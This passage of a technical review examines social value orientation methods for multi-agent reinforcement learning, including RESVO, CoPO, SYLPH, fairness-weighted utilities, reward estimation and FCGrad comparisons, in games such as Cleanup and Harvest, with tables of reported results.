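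### How agents with higher angles behaved

To see how orientation affects behaviour, McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, with a mean orientation of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. They recorded 100 episodes, each with five randomly drawn agents.

In HarvestPatch, an agent that never eats the last apple in a patch gets an abstention score of 1, and the score falls as the agent eats more of these apples or eats them earlier in the episode. Agents with higher angles abstained more (p = 0.006). They also kept further away from other agents (p = 0.016), which protects the apples because several agents in one patch can quickly strip it.

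In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution (p = 0.001) and left for the river while more apples were still in view (p < 0.001). Leaving early helps the group because the orchard keeps producing, whereas an agent that waits until the apples run out has to clean before anyone can eat again.

The researchers assigned the angles, so these links are less open to hidden causes than correlations in human studies. But the links come from only one population per game, which the researchers picked from those that had done well. The agents also tended to be more selfish than their targets, as measured by the reward angles they experienced, which were mostly lower.

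In a follow-up, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) used a more general measure of behaviour. They estimated the probability that two agents from the same population choose different actions in the same situation. They trained populations of four agents on a six-player version of HarvestPatch with 1,000 different maps. The probability was 0.37 when the agents' target orientations were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and 0.30 when all four were 45°. It was also 0.30 for agents with no SVO term.

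Both populations had a mean SVO of 45°, so this comparison isolates the effect of mixing on behaviour. It doesn't show whether the more varied population collected more apples.

In another experiment in the same study, however, varied behaviour alone did not increase reward. Increasing the population in HarvestPatch from one agent to eight, without any SVO term, raised the probability from 0 to 0.49. The average reward was 191.6 with one agent and 184.2 with eight, which was not a statistically significant difference. Any benefit of mixed orientations therefore probably depends on which behaviours they add.

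### Games with other incentives

HarvestPatch and Cleanup both resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested linear SVO in games with other incentives. The games came from Melting Pot 2.0, a suite that includes ready-made partners for testing trained agents.

In three of the games, two players move around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperating, and red ones, which stand for defecting. When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive the expected payoff from a matrix game in which each player's probability of cooperating is the green share of its collection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player with three green items and one red one earns 1.88 against a player with one of each. After each payoff, both players start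 again with one item of each colour.

The games used the payoff matrices of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. For each game, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, and repeated the training three times. For comparison, they trained groups of four selfish agents. In half of the episodes, an agent played with a copy of itself, and in the other half it played with another agent from its group.

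The experiments measured diversity by the mix of resources each agent had collected when it met its partner. The four selfish agents in a group had similar mixes. The SVO agents differed from each other in all three games, and those with higher angles behaved more cooperatively.

Theory predicts this result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, where cooperation is dominant for linear SVO agents above 33.7° and defection is dominant below 14.0°. The agents at 60° and 75° should therefore always cooperate, and the other two should always defect.

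In the Stag Hunt, two players who cooperate get 4 each, a defector always gets 2, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0. At all four angles, the best reply is to do what the partner does. Orientation changes only how likely the partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. By direct calculation, this probability must be above 1/(2 + 2 tan θ), which is 68% at −15°, 50% at 0°, 18% at 60° and 11% at 75°. Agents with high angles can therefore start to cooperate while their partners are still mostly defecting.

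The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players. A red mushroom rewards only the player who eats it, a green one rewards everyone, and a blue one rewards everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom slightly lowers the player's reward and destroys red mushrooms. Eating green and blue mushrooms freezes the player for a while but helps more mushrooms grow. Madhushani and colleagues used the same four angles plus 90°. Agents with low or negative angles ate more red mushrooms and even some orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue ones.

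These results extend the earlier finding about behaviour to more kinds of games and to the linear formula. They don't show whether mixing orientations improves social welfare, because Madhushani and colleagues measured what the agents collected and ate, not each population's total reward.

### Playing with new partners

The varied agents were meant mainly as training partners. An agent trained with only one kind of partner may do badly with others, so Madhushani and colleagues froze the SVO agents and trained a new, selfish agent, which they call a best-response agent, to earn as much as possible with them. They then tested it, without further learning, with new partners. In the two-player games, these included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and several versions of tit-for-tat.

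They trained other best-response agents with the frozen selfish agents. They also used fictitious co-play, in which the new agent trains with early and half-trained versions of its partners as well as the final ones. In each test, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1, and the scores below are averages over all the tests for a game.

| Game | SVO partners | SVO partners, co-play | Selfish partners | Selfish partners, co-play | No best-response training |
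|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.660 |

SVO partners gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, where they led by 0.02. Each score comes from three training runs, so such a small lead is weak evidence.

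The agents' behaviour in the Stag Hunt does support the idea behind the method. Agents trained with selfish partners always defected, because those partners had learned to defect. Agents trained with SVO partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

Training with SVO partners also taught the agents to adapt in Chicken, where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's choice. They defected against cooperators and tended to cooperate with defectors. They earned more than agents trained with selfish partners when the partner always cooperated, but most test partners were more likely to defect. The agents trained with selfish partners chose better against partners that cooperated about 40% of the time, and they had the higher average reward.

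In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the method failed because the SVO partners, despite their varied orientations, had learned to cooperate or defect unconditionally. A selfish agent earns most by defecting against either kind, so every best-response agent learned to defect. None had trained with a partner that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, as the tit-for-tat players in the tests do. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why the agents trained with SVO partners scored lower than the others even though all defected.

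In Externality Mushrooms, meeting half-trained partners mattered more than meeting partners with varied orientations. Fictitious co-play raised the score with both kinds of partner, and the version with selfish partners did best.

### Choosing the angles and seeing the rewards

In all these experiments, the researchers set the angles by hand, and the best angles depended on the game. Uniform altruists earned the highest total reward in HarvestPatch, while a mixed population with a mean of 75° did so in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues had to train 92 populations of 30 agents for each game to learn this. They left open how to find the best mix for a new game and suggested an evolutionary search. Later researchers have also let agents change their orientation during training.

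SVO agents also need to see other agents' rewards, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. Car manufacturers, for example, have no reason to make their cars report rewards to competitors' cars.

Mohamed and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same prediction to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. The best results for SVO came from using these estimates to adjust the policy update in Cleanup, where the group collected 1,205, compared with 1,405 with true rewards. The minimum return rose from 5 to 84.

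The same method did not work for SVO in Harvest. The agents collected 213, about the same as selfish agents and far below the 744 they had collected with true rewards. The method still needs the other agents' observations and actions during training, and it assumes that all agents value the same things. When two of five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the others could not tell and kept valuing those agents' apples at 1.

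## Experiments with agents that learn or adapt their orientation

A designer who gives agents fixed orientations has to search for good orientation angles in every game and let each agent see the others' rewards. Even then, a few agents may do most of the work while the rest benefit. Later studies have tried to remove these limits, usually one at a time. Most keep a weighted combination of an agent's own and others' outcomes, but change how the weights are set, how the outcomes are combined, or where the information about others comes from.

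### Learning how much reward to share

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, replace the angle with sharing ratios that the agents learn. Their method, RESVO, gives each agent an orientation function alongside its policy. This function takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a ratio between 0 and 1 for every agent, including itself. If wᵢⱼ is the ratio that agent i sets for agent j, then agent j trains on

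Uⱼ = wⱼⱼ rⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼ rᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the other agents i. The ratios that an agent sets need not add up to 1. An agent that eats an apple could keep 0.8 and pass 0.6 to each of two cleaners, which turns one apple into 2.0 units of training reward. Social welfare still rises by only 1.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play, and each updates its policy to raise the reward it receives after sharing.
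2. They play again with the updated policies.
3. Each agent adjusts its orientation function to raise its own reward from the environment in the new episodes.

The third step is selfish, because a harvester learns to share with a cleaner only if the cleaner's response brings the harvester more apples. To estimate that response, the algorithm differentiates through the other agents' policy updates, much as LOLA does. Despite its name, RESVO therefore resembles opponent shaping more than a fixed concern for others.

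An agent's role is the set of ratios at which it receives reward from everyone, and its policy takes its recent roles as an input. The algorithm shapes these roles by penalising the agents when the table of all the ratios is far from the nearest table of rank k, where the designer chooses k. (The rank is the number of independent patterns from which all the rows can be built by scaling and adding.) A further term favours roles that an observer could identify from an agent's past behaviour, which discourages agents from switching roles.

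The rank k is meant to match the number of roles, but it does so only loosely, because at rank 2 ten agents can still have ten different mixtures of the same two patterns.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared RESVO with four other learning methods. In LIO, agents learn to give each other incentives. LToS and D3C learn how to share reward but have no roles, while ROMA learns roles but doesn't share reward. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with k = 1, LToS and D3C soon reached mutual cooperation and then lost it, while LIO kept fluctuating. RESVO agents kept cooperating, and they stopped sharing reward once they had settled. Sharing can't have been rewarding cooperation by then, so something else must have kept it stable, such as policies that respond to the previous round.

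The second test was Escape Room, a game in which one agent can leave through a door for a reward of 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, which gives each of them a reward of −1. With three agents, two of which had to pull the lever, RESVO was the first to settle on a stable division of labour. D3C and LIO needed about four times as many samples, and LToS got stuck. Early in training, the RESVO agents at the lever shared reward with the one at the door, although the agent at the door would have to share its reward to compensate them. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that this fixes the door-opener's role first, and the others then take the role of pulling the lever. That explanation is hard to reconcile with sharing ratios between 0 and 1, because an agent whose own reward is −1 can only pass on a loss.

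In a small two-player Cleanup, the LToS and D3C agents hardly cleaned, so almost no apples grew. RESVO and LIO both produced one cleaner and one harvester, and the harvester kept sharing reward with the cleaner. In a ten-player Cleanup on a larger map, RESVO's average reward over ten runs was about twice LIO's. Adding RESVO's role components to LToS and D3C improved both.

With RESVO, the designer no longer has to choose angles but does have to choose k. In the ten-player game, which has two roles, RESVO did well with k between 2 and 4 and much worse with k at 1 or 9. The experiments had no baseline with a fixed SVO angle, so they cannot show whether learned sharing beats a well-chosen angle. RESVO also does not address inequality, because a cleaner's shared reward exists only in its training signal and the harvester still eats the apples. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed roles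 may be unfair for this reason.

### Letting the group's return set the angle

Another way to avoid choosing an angle by hand is to learn it as another parameter. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for simulated traffic. Its five environments include a roundabout, a tollgate and a parking lot, and some scenes have more than 40 vehicles at once. Each car has its own destination. Training each car only on its own reward makes the cars aggressive, while training them all on the summed reward can lead some to sacrifice themselves in ways real drivers would not.

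Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO) uses linear SVO with one change. Each car averages the rewards of only the cars within a set radius, rather than those of every other agent, so the set of rewards it counts changes as it drives. This removes much of the waste of weighting agents that the car's actions don't affect.

In a preliminary experiment on a simple roundabout, Peng and colleagues trained cars with angles drawn at random between 0° and 90° and gave each car its angle as an input. They then tested the cars at different angles, with every car set to the same angle in each test. The success rate peaked at an intermediate angle, but finding the best angle by trial and error would take a separate search in every environment.

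CoPO searches during training, using two nested updates. The inner update changes each policy by ordinary policy-gradient learning on the linear SVO objective. The outer update then changes the angle according to how the inner update affected the group:

(change in the group's return per change in the policy) × (change in the new policy per change in the angle).

The first factor is the collective gradient at the new policy. The second is easy to compute because the inner update depends on the angle only through its cosine and sine. In practice, CoPO learns the mean and spread of a normal distribution and draws the cars' angles from it, so the population can contain a mixture of orientations.

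CoPO combines SVO with the gradient methods of the earlier section, but it uses the collective gradient only to adjust the orientation. Collective training applies that gradient directly to the policies, and AgA and FCGrad combine it with the individual gradient. In CoPO, each car's policy still learns from the car's own reward and its neighbours' rewards. The car's actions affect these rewards more clearly than they affect the average reward of 40 cars.

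The results below come from applying this rule to small games, not from the paper. Suppose the two players in the public goods game share an angle φ. With a learning rate of α, one policy step changes each contribution by α(0.75 sin φ − 0.25 cos φ). Raising φ increases this amount at every angle from 0° to 90°, and larger contributions always raise total welfare. The rule therefore keeps raising the angle until contributions reach their maximum or the angle reaches the end of its range. It continues past 18.4°, where a player's weighted reward starts to rise with its own contribution, and past 45°, where each player gives equal weight to its own reward and the other's.

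In the tragedy of the commons, the rule raises the players' angle when they take too much, because a higher angle makes them cut back faster. It lowers the angle when they take too little, because self-interest then moves them towards the collective optimum. Two players fixed at 75° can get stuck taking too little, but under this rule their angle would fall.

The outer update accounts for only the next policy step, so it can favour an angle that helps the group immediately over one that would lead to a better equilibrium later. The method is also more complex than fixed SVO, because each agent estimates three long-run values (its own, its neighbours' and the group's) and the algorithm needs every agent's rewards during training.

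Peng and colleagues report that CoPO outperformed the multi-agent baselines they tested on several measures, and that the cars developed varied social behaviour that made the traffic safer. Traffic differs from Cleanup because a car that gives way usually still reaches its destination, whereas an agent that cleans the river all day may never eat.

### Choosing an angle for each encounter

A learned population average does not help two identical agents that meet head-on. If both are selfish they block each other, and if both are altruistic they both wait. In 2024, Chengyang He and colleagues introduced SYLPH, a path-finding method for teams of robots that uses SVO to break such ties.

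Path-finding systems often run the same trained network on every robot, which makes it easy to add more robots. But two robots with the same network tend to respond in the same way at a bottleneck. In SYLPH, a learning-based planner, each robot predicts which other robot will affect it most and selects an SVO towards that robot. It keeps this SVO until another robot becomes more influential, and a second policy uses the SVO to choose the robot's movements. Robots can also see their neighbours' current SVOs. This lets one robot act selfishly and go first while the other gives way, and they can reverse these roles at the next encounter. SYLPH outperformed other learning-based planners on random, room-like and maze-like maps in experiments by He and colleagues.

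These robots are on one team and have no conflict of interest. SYLPH therefore supports the idea that different orientations help identical agents coordinate, which was one explanation for the success of mixed populations in Cleanup. It is not evidence that adaptive orientations make self-interested agents cooperate.

### Adding a preference for fairness

Learning the weights does not solve the problem that linear SVO has no preference for equal shares. Wei and colleagues change the formula itself. For two agents with returns R_self and R_other, their utility is

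U = (a · R_self^ρ + (1 − a) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight a controls selfishness and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 this is linear SVO. As ρ falls, the utility depends more and more on whichever return is lower, and as ρ approaches minus infinity only the lower one counts. (Wei and colleagues describe ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but in their formula that point is ρ = 1.)

The table shows how much difference this makes with the settings chosen for Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. It gives an agent's utility, calculated from the formula, for four ways to divide a total return of 200.

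| Own return, other's return | Linear SVO, a = 0.3 | With fairness, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50, 150 | 120 | 111 |
| 200, 0 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0, 200 | 140 | 33.6 |

With a = 0.3, the linear agent has an SVO angle of 66.8° and most prefers to give everything away. The agent with the fairness preference gives the other's return the same weight, but its preferred division is about 51 for itself and 149 for the other. The formula cannot be applied directly to negative returns, so the method computes the utility of gains and of losses separately and subtracts one from the other.

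The main experiment used a two-player version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times and compared their method with selfish training, collective training and inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when it earns more or less than the others. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode.

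| Method | Group reward per step | Reward per cleaning action | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO with fairness | 0.31 | 1.03 | 9 of 10 |
| Collective training | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.82 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish training | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0 of 10 |

With two players, collective training is linear SVO at 45°, so this table includes a comparison with SVO, although the paper does not label it as one. Both methods produced almost the same amount of cleaning, but the group with the fairness preference earned 72% more. Under collective training, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The fairness group likely earned more because two agents who both clean and eat can collect apples faster than a single harvester.

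The two methods also had different values of a, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of fairness. A further experiment held a at 0.3 and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2. Total cleaning hardly changed, but the agents divided both the cleaning and the apples more evenly. Lowering a, which makes the agents less selfish, increased total cleaning. When a became very small, equality fell sharply, because an agent that cares almost only about the other agent has little reason to eat.

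Fairness mattered less in Harvest. With two agents, those trained with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for collective training and 0.49 for selfish training, but these results come from a single random seed. Every method already scored at least 0.88 for equality, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a five-player version, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference. An extreme value of −10 improved the result, but the agents still overharvested.

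The method produces fairer cooperation in a small public goods game, but the designer has to tune two numbers instead of one. Wei and colleagues used ρ = 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest, and they suggest that future agents should find the right levels themselves. They also warn that when an agent's actions hardly affect the others, the others' rewards add noise and slow its learning. This problem is likely to be worse in large groups.

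### Maximising the logarithms of returns

As ρ approaches 0, the formula above becomes a weighted geometric mean. Its logarithm is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two returns, which is the proportional fairness objective that Xu and colleagues analysed in small games. Their learning method applies the same objective to expected returns in games that last multiple steps. The weight on the logarithms of the others' returns is again α.

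The logarithm leads to a simple change in the policy update. In ordinary policy-gradient learning, the algorithm weights each action by its advantage. Here it adds up the advantages for all the agents, after dividing each one by that agent's expected return from the start of the episode:

Aᵢ / Vᵢ + α Σ Aⱼ / Vⱼ.

Suppose α = 1 and one agent expects to eat 2 apples while another expects 20. Giving the first agent one more apple adds 0.5 to this sum, and giving the second one more adds 0.05. The first agent's extra apple therefore counts ten times as much, and the difference shrinks as the agents' expected totals become more equal.

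Xu and colleagues tested the method in seven-player Cleanup with a separate network for each agent. They first set α = 1, so all agents pursued the same objective, and compared the sum of logarithms with the ordinary sum of returns. By the end of training, the groups that used logarithms ate about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. The groups that used the ordinary sum ate about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest. Their Gini coefficient was near 0.8, which is an equality score of about 0.2.

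By definition, the best policy for the plain sum collects at least as many apples as the best policy for any other objective. The groups that used the plain sum collected fewer, so they must have failed to learn a good policy. Their lower total therefore does not show that logarithms define group welfare better. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to learn to the weak link between a shared reward and an agent's own actions, which traps agents in poor specialised roles. Dividing by expected return reduces the signal from agents who already earn a lot.

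The training run was also short, at 300,000 time steps, compared with 5 million in the Cleanup experiments of Mohamed and colleagues. The plain sum might have caught up with more training or a stronger algorithm, and Xu and colleagues suggest testing it with newer algorithms. Their result is good evidence that the fair objective is easier to learn in this setting, but weak evidence about how the two objectives would eventually compare.

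The fair objective also worked best with less than full altruism. With an algorithm based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO, a policy-gradient method), groups with α = 0.7 ate the most apples. Groups with α = 1 did worst on total apples and equality, and those with α = 0.2 cleaned too little. A simpler algorithm did best at α = 0.5, but its results were noisy. So the designer still has to choose an altruism weight, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at every setting in the PPO experiment.

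The setup also limits how far the result might generalize, because episodes lasted only 100 steps and the seven agents' demand for apples did not exceed the supply. Scarcer apples would make for a harder test of fairness. Nobody has proved that the learning process converges, and the PPO version uses the fair advantage in a formula whose guarantee of steady improvement was not derived for that advantage. FCGrad is also designed to equalize returns, but it does so by changing the direction of the gradient.

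### Estimating rewards that agents cannot see

All the methods so far use other agents' true rewards at some point in training. Mohamed and colleagues replace these rewards with predictions that each agent makes with a model of its own reward.

Rewards are rare, and an agent that settles into cleaning stops eating apples, so its model may no longer predict an apple's reward accurately. Each agent therefore keeps up to 2,048 of its own past steps with a nonzero reward and continues to train its model on them. The social preference is off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

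The predictions can be used in learning in two ways. One version adds them to the reward through the usual SVO term. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the policy update, as gradient-alignment methods do. However, Mohamed and colleagues point out that it does not follow the gradient of any fixed social objective. In this version, the agent uses its own value estimates to calculate how much better another agent's last step went than expected, averages these scores over the other agents, and adds the weighted average to its own advantage.

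The update version also gives others less weight than the chosen angle suggests, because the agent's own advantage always stays in the sum. In a five-player Escape Room, the selected angle was 60° and the selected strength was 5. These settings gave a weight of 4.33 on others and 3.5 on self, equivalent to an angle of 51.1°.

The table shows results for SVO and inequity aversion in Cleanup with five agents and Harvest with seven. Each figure is an average over eight runs that were not used to choose the settings.

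| Preference and source of rewards | Cleanup total | Cleanup minimum | Harvest total | Harvest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| SVO, true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| SVO, estimates in the reward | 1,357 | 0 | 280 | 4 |
| SVO, estimates in the update | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

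The 95% interval around the Cleanup total of 1,405 is ±316, so the totals for the three SVO versions do not clearly differ, but the versions do differ in how the apples are divided among the agents. The fairer result comes from changing the update. Estimation alone does not produce it, because the poorest agent still gets nothing when the estimates enter through the reward.

Inequity aversion, not SVO, produced the fairest result, with the poorest agent collecting 252 apples, close to an equal share of 271. True rewards are misleading for an inequity-averse agent because an agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner may be about to eat. If the penalty for being ahead is strong, agents then stop eating. The look-ahead corrects this by adding an estimate of what the other agent can expect to earn from its new position.

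Harvest is harder because the reward model has to learn from images in which a beam hit, worth −50, far outweighs an apple, worth 1. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control experiment with the SVO angle set to 0°, so that the added term depended only on the agent's own recent reward. These agents collected 302 with a minimum of 31, better on both measures than ordinary selfish agents and SVO agents that used estimated rewards. Some of the gain from an SVO term can therefore come from rescaling an agent's own reward, without any concern for others. Rescaling cannot explain the 744 that SVO agents collected with true rewards, but a study that compares SVO only with plain selfish training may overstate the benefit of caring about others.

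Estimated rewards do not always cause the failure seen in Harvest. When agents cared only about the others' outcomes, and not also about their own as in SVO, the update version collected 416, but its poorest agent got 9.

Estimating rewards led to a different problem in Escape Room. With five agents, three of whom must pull the lever, the best possible total is 17. SVO agents with true rewards averaged 14.9, but those with estimates in the update averaged 4.7, and those with estimates in the reward got 0. Agents that never reach an open door never experience the reward of 10, so they cannot recognise it when another agent gets it. The look-ahead helped the agents with estimates in the reward reach about half the optimum.

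In every group that solved Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave inequity-averse agents a running record of who had been ahead in past episodes, and reduced an agent's gains when it had been ahead. The agents began to share the work of pulling the lever, and the poorest agent's average return rose from −1 to 1.27. The group's total return fell from 17 to 13.1 because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

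The number of predictions grows with the square of the group size, so large groups require much more computation. In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. When agents saw only a 15 × 15 window, the fairest method in Cleanup failed because the look-ahead evaluated positions inaccurately from a partial view. The update version was more robust to this restriction when agents cared only about others' outcomes.

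### What the improvements cost

In experiments, agents have learned or adapted their orientation without a fixed angle set by hand, but the methods have other requirements. RESVO needs a good guess at the number of roles, and CoPO needs the group's reward and a second level of learning. Fairness preferences have removed much of the inequality in Cleanup, in groups of two and seven, but they require a fairness or altruism weight that suits the game, and their effect in Harvest has been less clear. In Cleanup, agents can also learn without access to others' true rewards if, during training, they can see what the others observe and do. This worked even when two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. With SVO, using this information in place of true rewards has not worked in Harvest.

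None of these experiments removed all three limits. Inequity aversion with estimated rewards comes closest, since agents achieved high output and nearly equal shares without access to others' rewards. But the researchers chose its weights through a separate search for each game, and its success depended on agents seeing the whole map.

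## How social value orientation compares with other methods

Two studies from 2025 provide the most detail on how SVO compares with other ways of getting agents to cooperate. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* compares FCGrad with AgA and five other baselines, one of them close to linear SVO. Guo and colleagues tested SVO in nine games but did not include a gradient-alignment method.

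### FCGrad in three unequal games

The FCGrad experiments use games from Guo and colleagues' suite, changed so that some agents have an advantage. Unfair Coins has a green agent and a red agent. Each earns 1 for any coin it collects and loses 2 when the other agent collects a coin of its colour. On average, 15 out of 16 coins are green, whereas the usual game has equal numbers of green and red coins. Cleanup and Harvest each have four agents with fixed starting positions. In Cleanup, two agents start near the waste and two near the orchard. In Harvest, two start near the apples and two further away.

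The researchers scored each method by its mean, geometric mean and minimum return. The geometric mean of four returns is the fourth root of their product, so it falls sharply when any agent earns little.

These scores can favour different outcomes in Unfair Coins, where equality is expensive. The table shows what the agents would earn from 15 green coins and one red coin if they collected all of them and the red agent took some of the green ones. (An average over many coins makes the half coin possible.)

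| Green coins taken by red | Green's return | Red's return | Total | Geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 3.9 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 0 |

The total is highest in the top row, the geometric mean in the middle row and the minimum in the bottom row. FCGrad had the highest minimum of all the methods, and its two agents ended with nearly identical returns. But with equal returns, the pair can earn at most 9 of the 16 available.

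In Cleanup, FCGrad had the highest geometric mean and minimum, and its mean was comparable to collective training's. Under collective training, an agent that started near the orchard took most of the apples, while one that started near the waste mainly cleaned. In Harvest, FCGrad led on all three scores. The study reports these returns only in plots, but it lists Gini coefficients, where lower means more equal.

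| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Collective training | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Selfish training | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |

These Gini coefficients mean little without the agents' returns. Inequity aversion had the lowest coefficient in Harvest, but its agents performed poorly. Selfish training had a coefficient of 0.509, so at least one agent must have had a negative return, because the coefficient for two agents cannot exceed 0.5 when both returns are zero or more. The geometric mean is not meaningful when a return is negative.

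FCGrad's agents also had less equal returns in Cleanup than the paper's phrase "reasonably similar returns" suggests. Their Gini coefficient was 0.223, close to the 0.25 of four agents whose returns are in the ratio 1:2:3:4. Despite the theorem that returns converge to the same value, these agents' returns were still unequal when training ended.

### What conflict handling adds

The Weighted baseline is FCGrad without its rule for conflicting gradients. Although it is not called SVO, its fixed mixes correspond, as shown earlier, to linear SVO at 18.4° in Unfair Coins, 47.9° in Cleanup and 56.3° in Harvest. Comparing it with FCGrad therefore shows what the rule adds to linear SVO at those angles. With the rule, the Gini coefficient was lower by 0.038, 0.043 and 0.053 in the three games, and the minimum return was higher in all of them. Each result is an average over four random seeds, and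 the Gini coefficients have no reported measure of spread, so it is unclear how reliable these differences are.

The low Gini coefficient of the Weighted baseline in Unfair Coins may be partly a coincidence. Suppose the red agent leaves a green coin for the green agent. Red gives up 1, while green gains 3 because it earns 1 instead of losing 2. If we ignore delays and the effort of reaching coins, a linear SVO agent prefers to leave the coin when tan θ is above 1/3 (θ > 18.4°). The baseline is exactly at that threshold, so its agents have no preference between taking the other's coins and leaving them.

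At a slightly higher angle, each agent would leave the other's coins alone, and the green agent would earn 15 times as much as the red one. At a slightly lower angle, each would take every coin it could reach. No fixed angle makes linear SVO agents aim for equal returns here. FCGrad can make agents aim for equal returns because it compares each agent's return with the group's mean, and this is probably its clearest advantage over linear SVO.

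The other two games give weaker evidence because the researchers did not tune the baseline separately. They tried several values of β for FCGrad in Harvest, found that 0.7 to 0.8 worked best, and used 0.8 for both methods. A different angle might have suited linear SVO better. The comparison with PCGrad has a similar problem because PCGrad gives the two gradients equal weight when they do not conflict, whereas FCGrad puts 0.7 on the collective gradient in Cleanup. PCGrad's poor result there could come from its lower weight on the collective gradient as well as from how it handles conflicts.

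Weighted and linear SVO also match only approximately, partly because of the separate value estimates mentioned earlier and partly because of the learning algorithm, PPO. PPO limits the size of policy changes, and applying that limit to two objectives separately is not the same as applying it to their sum. Many PPO implementations also rescale the advantages to a standard spread. If this one rescales the individual and collective advantages separately, the effective angles differ from those above.

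### AgA outside its original setting

AgA learned poorly in this version of Cleanup. Its agents were more equal than those under collective training, but their returns were lower than FCGrad's. In Harvest, AgA did better than selfish training and inequity aversion but worse than FCGrad. Li and colleagues also tested AgA in Cleanup and Harvest, but their experiments differ from these in ways that could affect its performance.

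| Setting | Tests by Li and colleagues | FCGrad study |
|---|---|---|
| Collective objective | Welfare plus a term for even shares | Mean return only |
| Agents' networks under AgA | One shared network | A separate network for each agent |
| Sign of λ | One sign for the whole group | A sign for each agent |
| Size of λ | 100 in the larger experiments | Not stated |

The missing value of λ matters most, because it determines how strongly AgA favours or reverses self-interest. Even the same λ would have a different effect in the two studies, because dividing the group's return by four also divides the collective gradient by four. This gives the individual gradient four times as much relative weight.

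The FCGrad study's formula for AgA also differs from the original. Li and colleagues write the formula for losses. Rewriting it for returns should reverse the sign of the second-order term relative to the individual gradient, but the FCGrad study keeps the original sign. In the earlier tragedy of the commons, with each player taking 0.255 and λ at −1, the original formula changes each share by −0.175 times the learning rate, while the FCGrad version changes it by −0.335 times the learning rate. This may be only a notation error that does not affect the code.

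The FCGrad experiments therefore show only that one implementation of AgA did poorly in a new setting. They don't establish whether a different λ would have fixed the problem.

### SVO across nine environments

Guo and colleagues used the angle penalty and gave every agent in a game the same target. For each game, they chose the weight that worked best at 90° and kept it for all five angles they tested, from 0° to 90°. They compared SVO with individual rewards, common rewards and MAPPO, a form of centralised training in which one value network receives information from all the agents.

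Their suite also contains a second version of SVO, called reward exchange. It is the same as linear SVO apart from scale, so each exchange ratio they tried corresponds to an angle. With seven agents, for example, counting each other agent's reward half as much as one's own gives tan θ = 6 × 0.5, or 71.6°. The last column below shows the result at the smallest ratio that reached at least 95% of the best return, with the equivalent angle.

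| Game (number of agents) | Individual reward | Common reward | Angle penalty, 90° | Reward exchange as linear SVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | 39 | 164 | 162 | 162 at 26.6° |
| Harvest: Open (7) | 67 | 420 | 255 | 420 at 80.5° |
| Harvest: Closed (7) | 71 | 338 | 310 | 323 at 77.5° |
| Harvest: Partnership (7) | 69 | 342 | 234 | 328 at 77.5° |
| Cleanup (7) | 0 | 970 | 1,411 | 1,780 at 71.6° |
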